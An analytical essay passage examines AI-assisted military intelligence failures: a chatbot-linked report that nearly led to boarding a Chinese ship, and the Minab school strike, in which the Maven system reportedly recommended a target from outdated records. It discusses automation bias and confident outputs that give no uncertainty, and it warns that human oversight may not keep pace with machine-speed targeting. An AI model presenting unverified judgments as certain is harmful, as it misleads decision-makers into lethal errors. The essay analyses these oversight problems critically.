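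The story rests on anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying information came from, didn't respond to CNN, and Central Command had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

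None of these accounts mentions a probability or a level of confidence. The chatbot may have answered without expressing doubt, or it may have expressed doubt that the analyst left out or that was lost when the AI rewrote the findings in official form. These failures need different remedies, but the public evidence doesn't show which one occurred. The official format may also have reassured readers, since Ynet notes that decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable.

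Commentators have been more willing to name a cause. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain in briefings the uncertainty behind their data, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. Both explanations are plausible, but Keating also says it is unclear from CNN's report exactly how the analyst used the AI and how the error came to light.

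Officials could have made the preparations without trusting the report too much. An official who thought that missing a nuclear shipment was 19 times as bad as boarding a harmless ship would board if the probability of a nuclear shipment was above 5%. Getting ready to board risks far less than boarding and leaves time to check, so it can make sense at an even lower probability. But a needless boarding could have led to fighting with China, so a ratio of 19 is hard to defend for the country as a whole. It might suit an official who would take the blame for letting the parts through. Nobody has reported what the officials believed beforehand or what they feared.

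### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

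The strike was a false alarm in the sense that the site was treated as a military target when it was not one, and the people harmed had no part in the decision. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door.

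An analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to *Los Angeles Times* reporting relayed by The Decoder, but the tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database, so the warning never reached the people who needed it.

Accounts of the AI's part differ. The military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. According to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labeled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in civilian harm hadn't assessed the site. By contrast, the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. heise online's *Alleged US attack on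 school in Iran* adds that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because an outdated record can mislead both a person and a program. Semafor points out that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it, although satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Other statements are judgments rather than reports of what happened. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Human Rights Watch (2026) considers the strike a violation of the laws of war that can't be dismissed as a blameless mistake.

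The public record contains no estimate of the probability that the site was military, and no sign that the reviewers saw how old the information was. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings on November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The database is known to have held a category, and a category on its own looks certain. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 records are out of date. If all 1,000 carry the same label, a reviewer can't tell which ones to check, and spending ten minutes on each would take 167 hours. If each record shows when someone last confirmed it, the reviewer can check the 100 oldest in about 17 hours.

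Later changes to Maven move in that direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), again drawing on Bloomberg, describes dozens of them. The system can now re-examine the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information and strengthened its reviews before strikes. But Maven can't correct the official databases, so errors there can remain. None of the reports describes Maven giving a probability or includes figures on how often its flags are right. If most flags are false, tired analysts may dismiss them the way hospital staff dismiss unreliable sepsis alerts.

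The pace of the war made checking harder. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions. Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. These informed opinions are about targeting in general and don't establish how long anyone spent on the school.

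### Learning from cases that went wrong

Journalists wrote about the ship and the school because something had gone badly wrong, or nearly had. Such cases can show that a kind of failure is possible, and sometimes where a check was missing, but not how often it happens. To estimate that, someone would need to count the AI-assisted reports that were right and the threats that an AI overlooked, which seldom make news unless disaster follows.

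A few failures also can't show that AI made things worse. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that no AI was involved and that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looks beyond single incidents to early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. The analysis found more civilian harm after the technology arrived and no evidence that it had reduced harm. The increase could have other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules.

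Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded. The ship story took months to come out, and then only because people talked to reporters. If officials had quietly corrected the report a day earlier, there might have been no story. Cases in which someone rightly doubted a machine can go unrecorded too. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and didn't pass it on. He was right and became famous, but famous successes and failures are both poor guides to how often people correctly overrule machines.

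Mandel and Barnes could measure accuracy because they scored a large set of forecasts, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Militaries could do the same with AI-assisted assessments by recording each one and checking it later. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without such checks nobody can say whether the tools are making things better or worse. The Pentagon seems to have moved away from such checks. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that it cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database.
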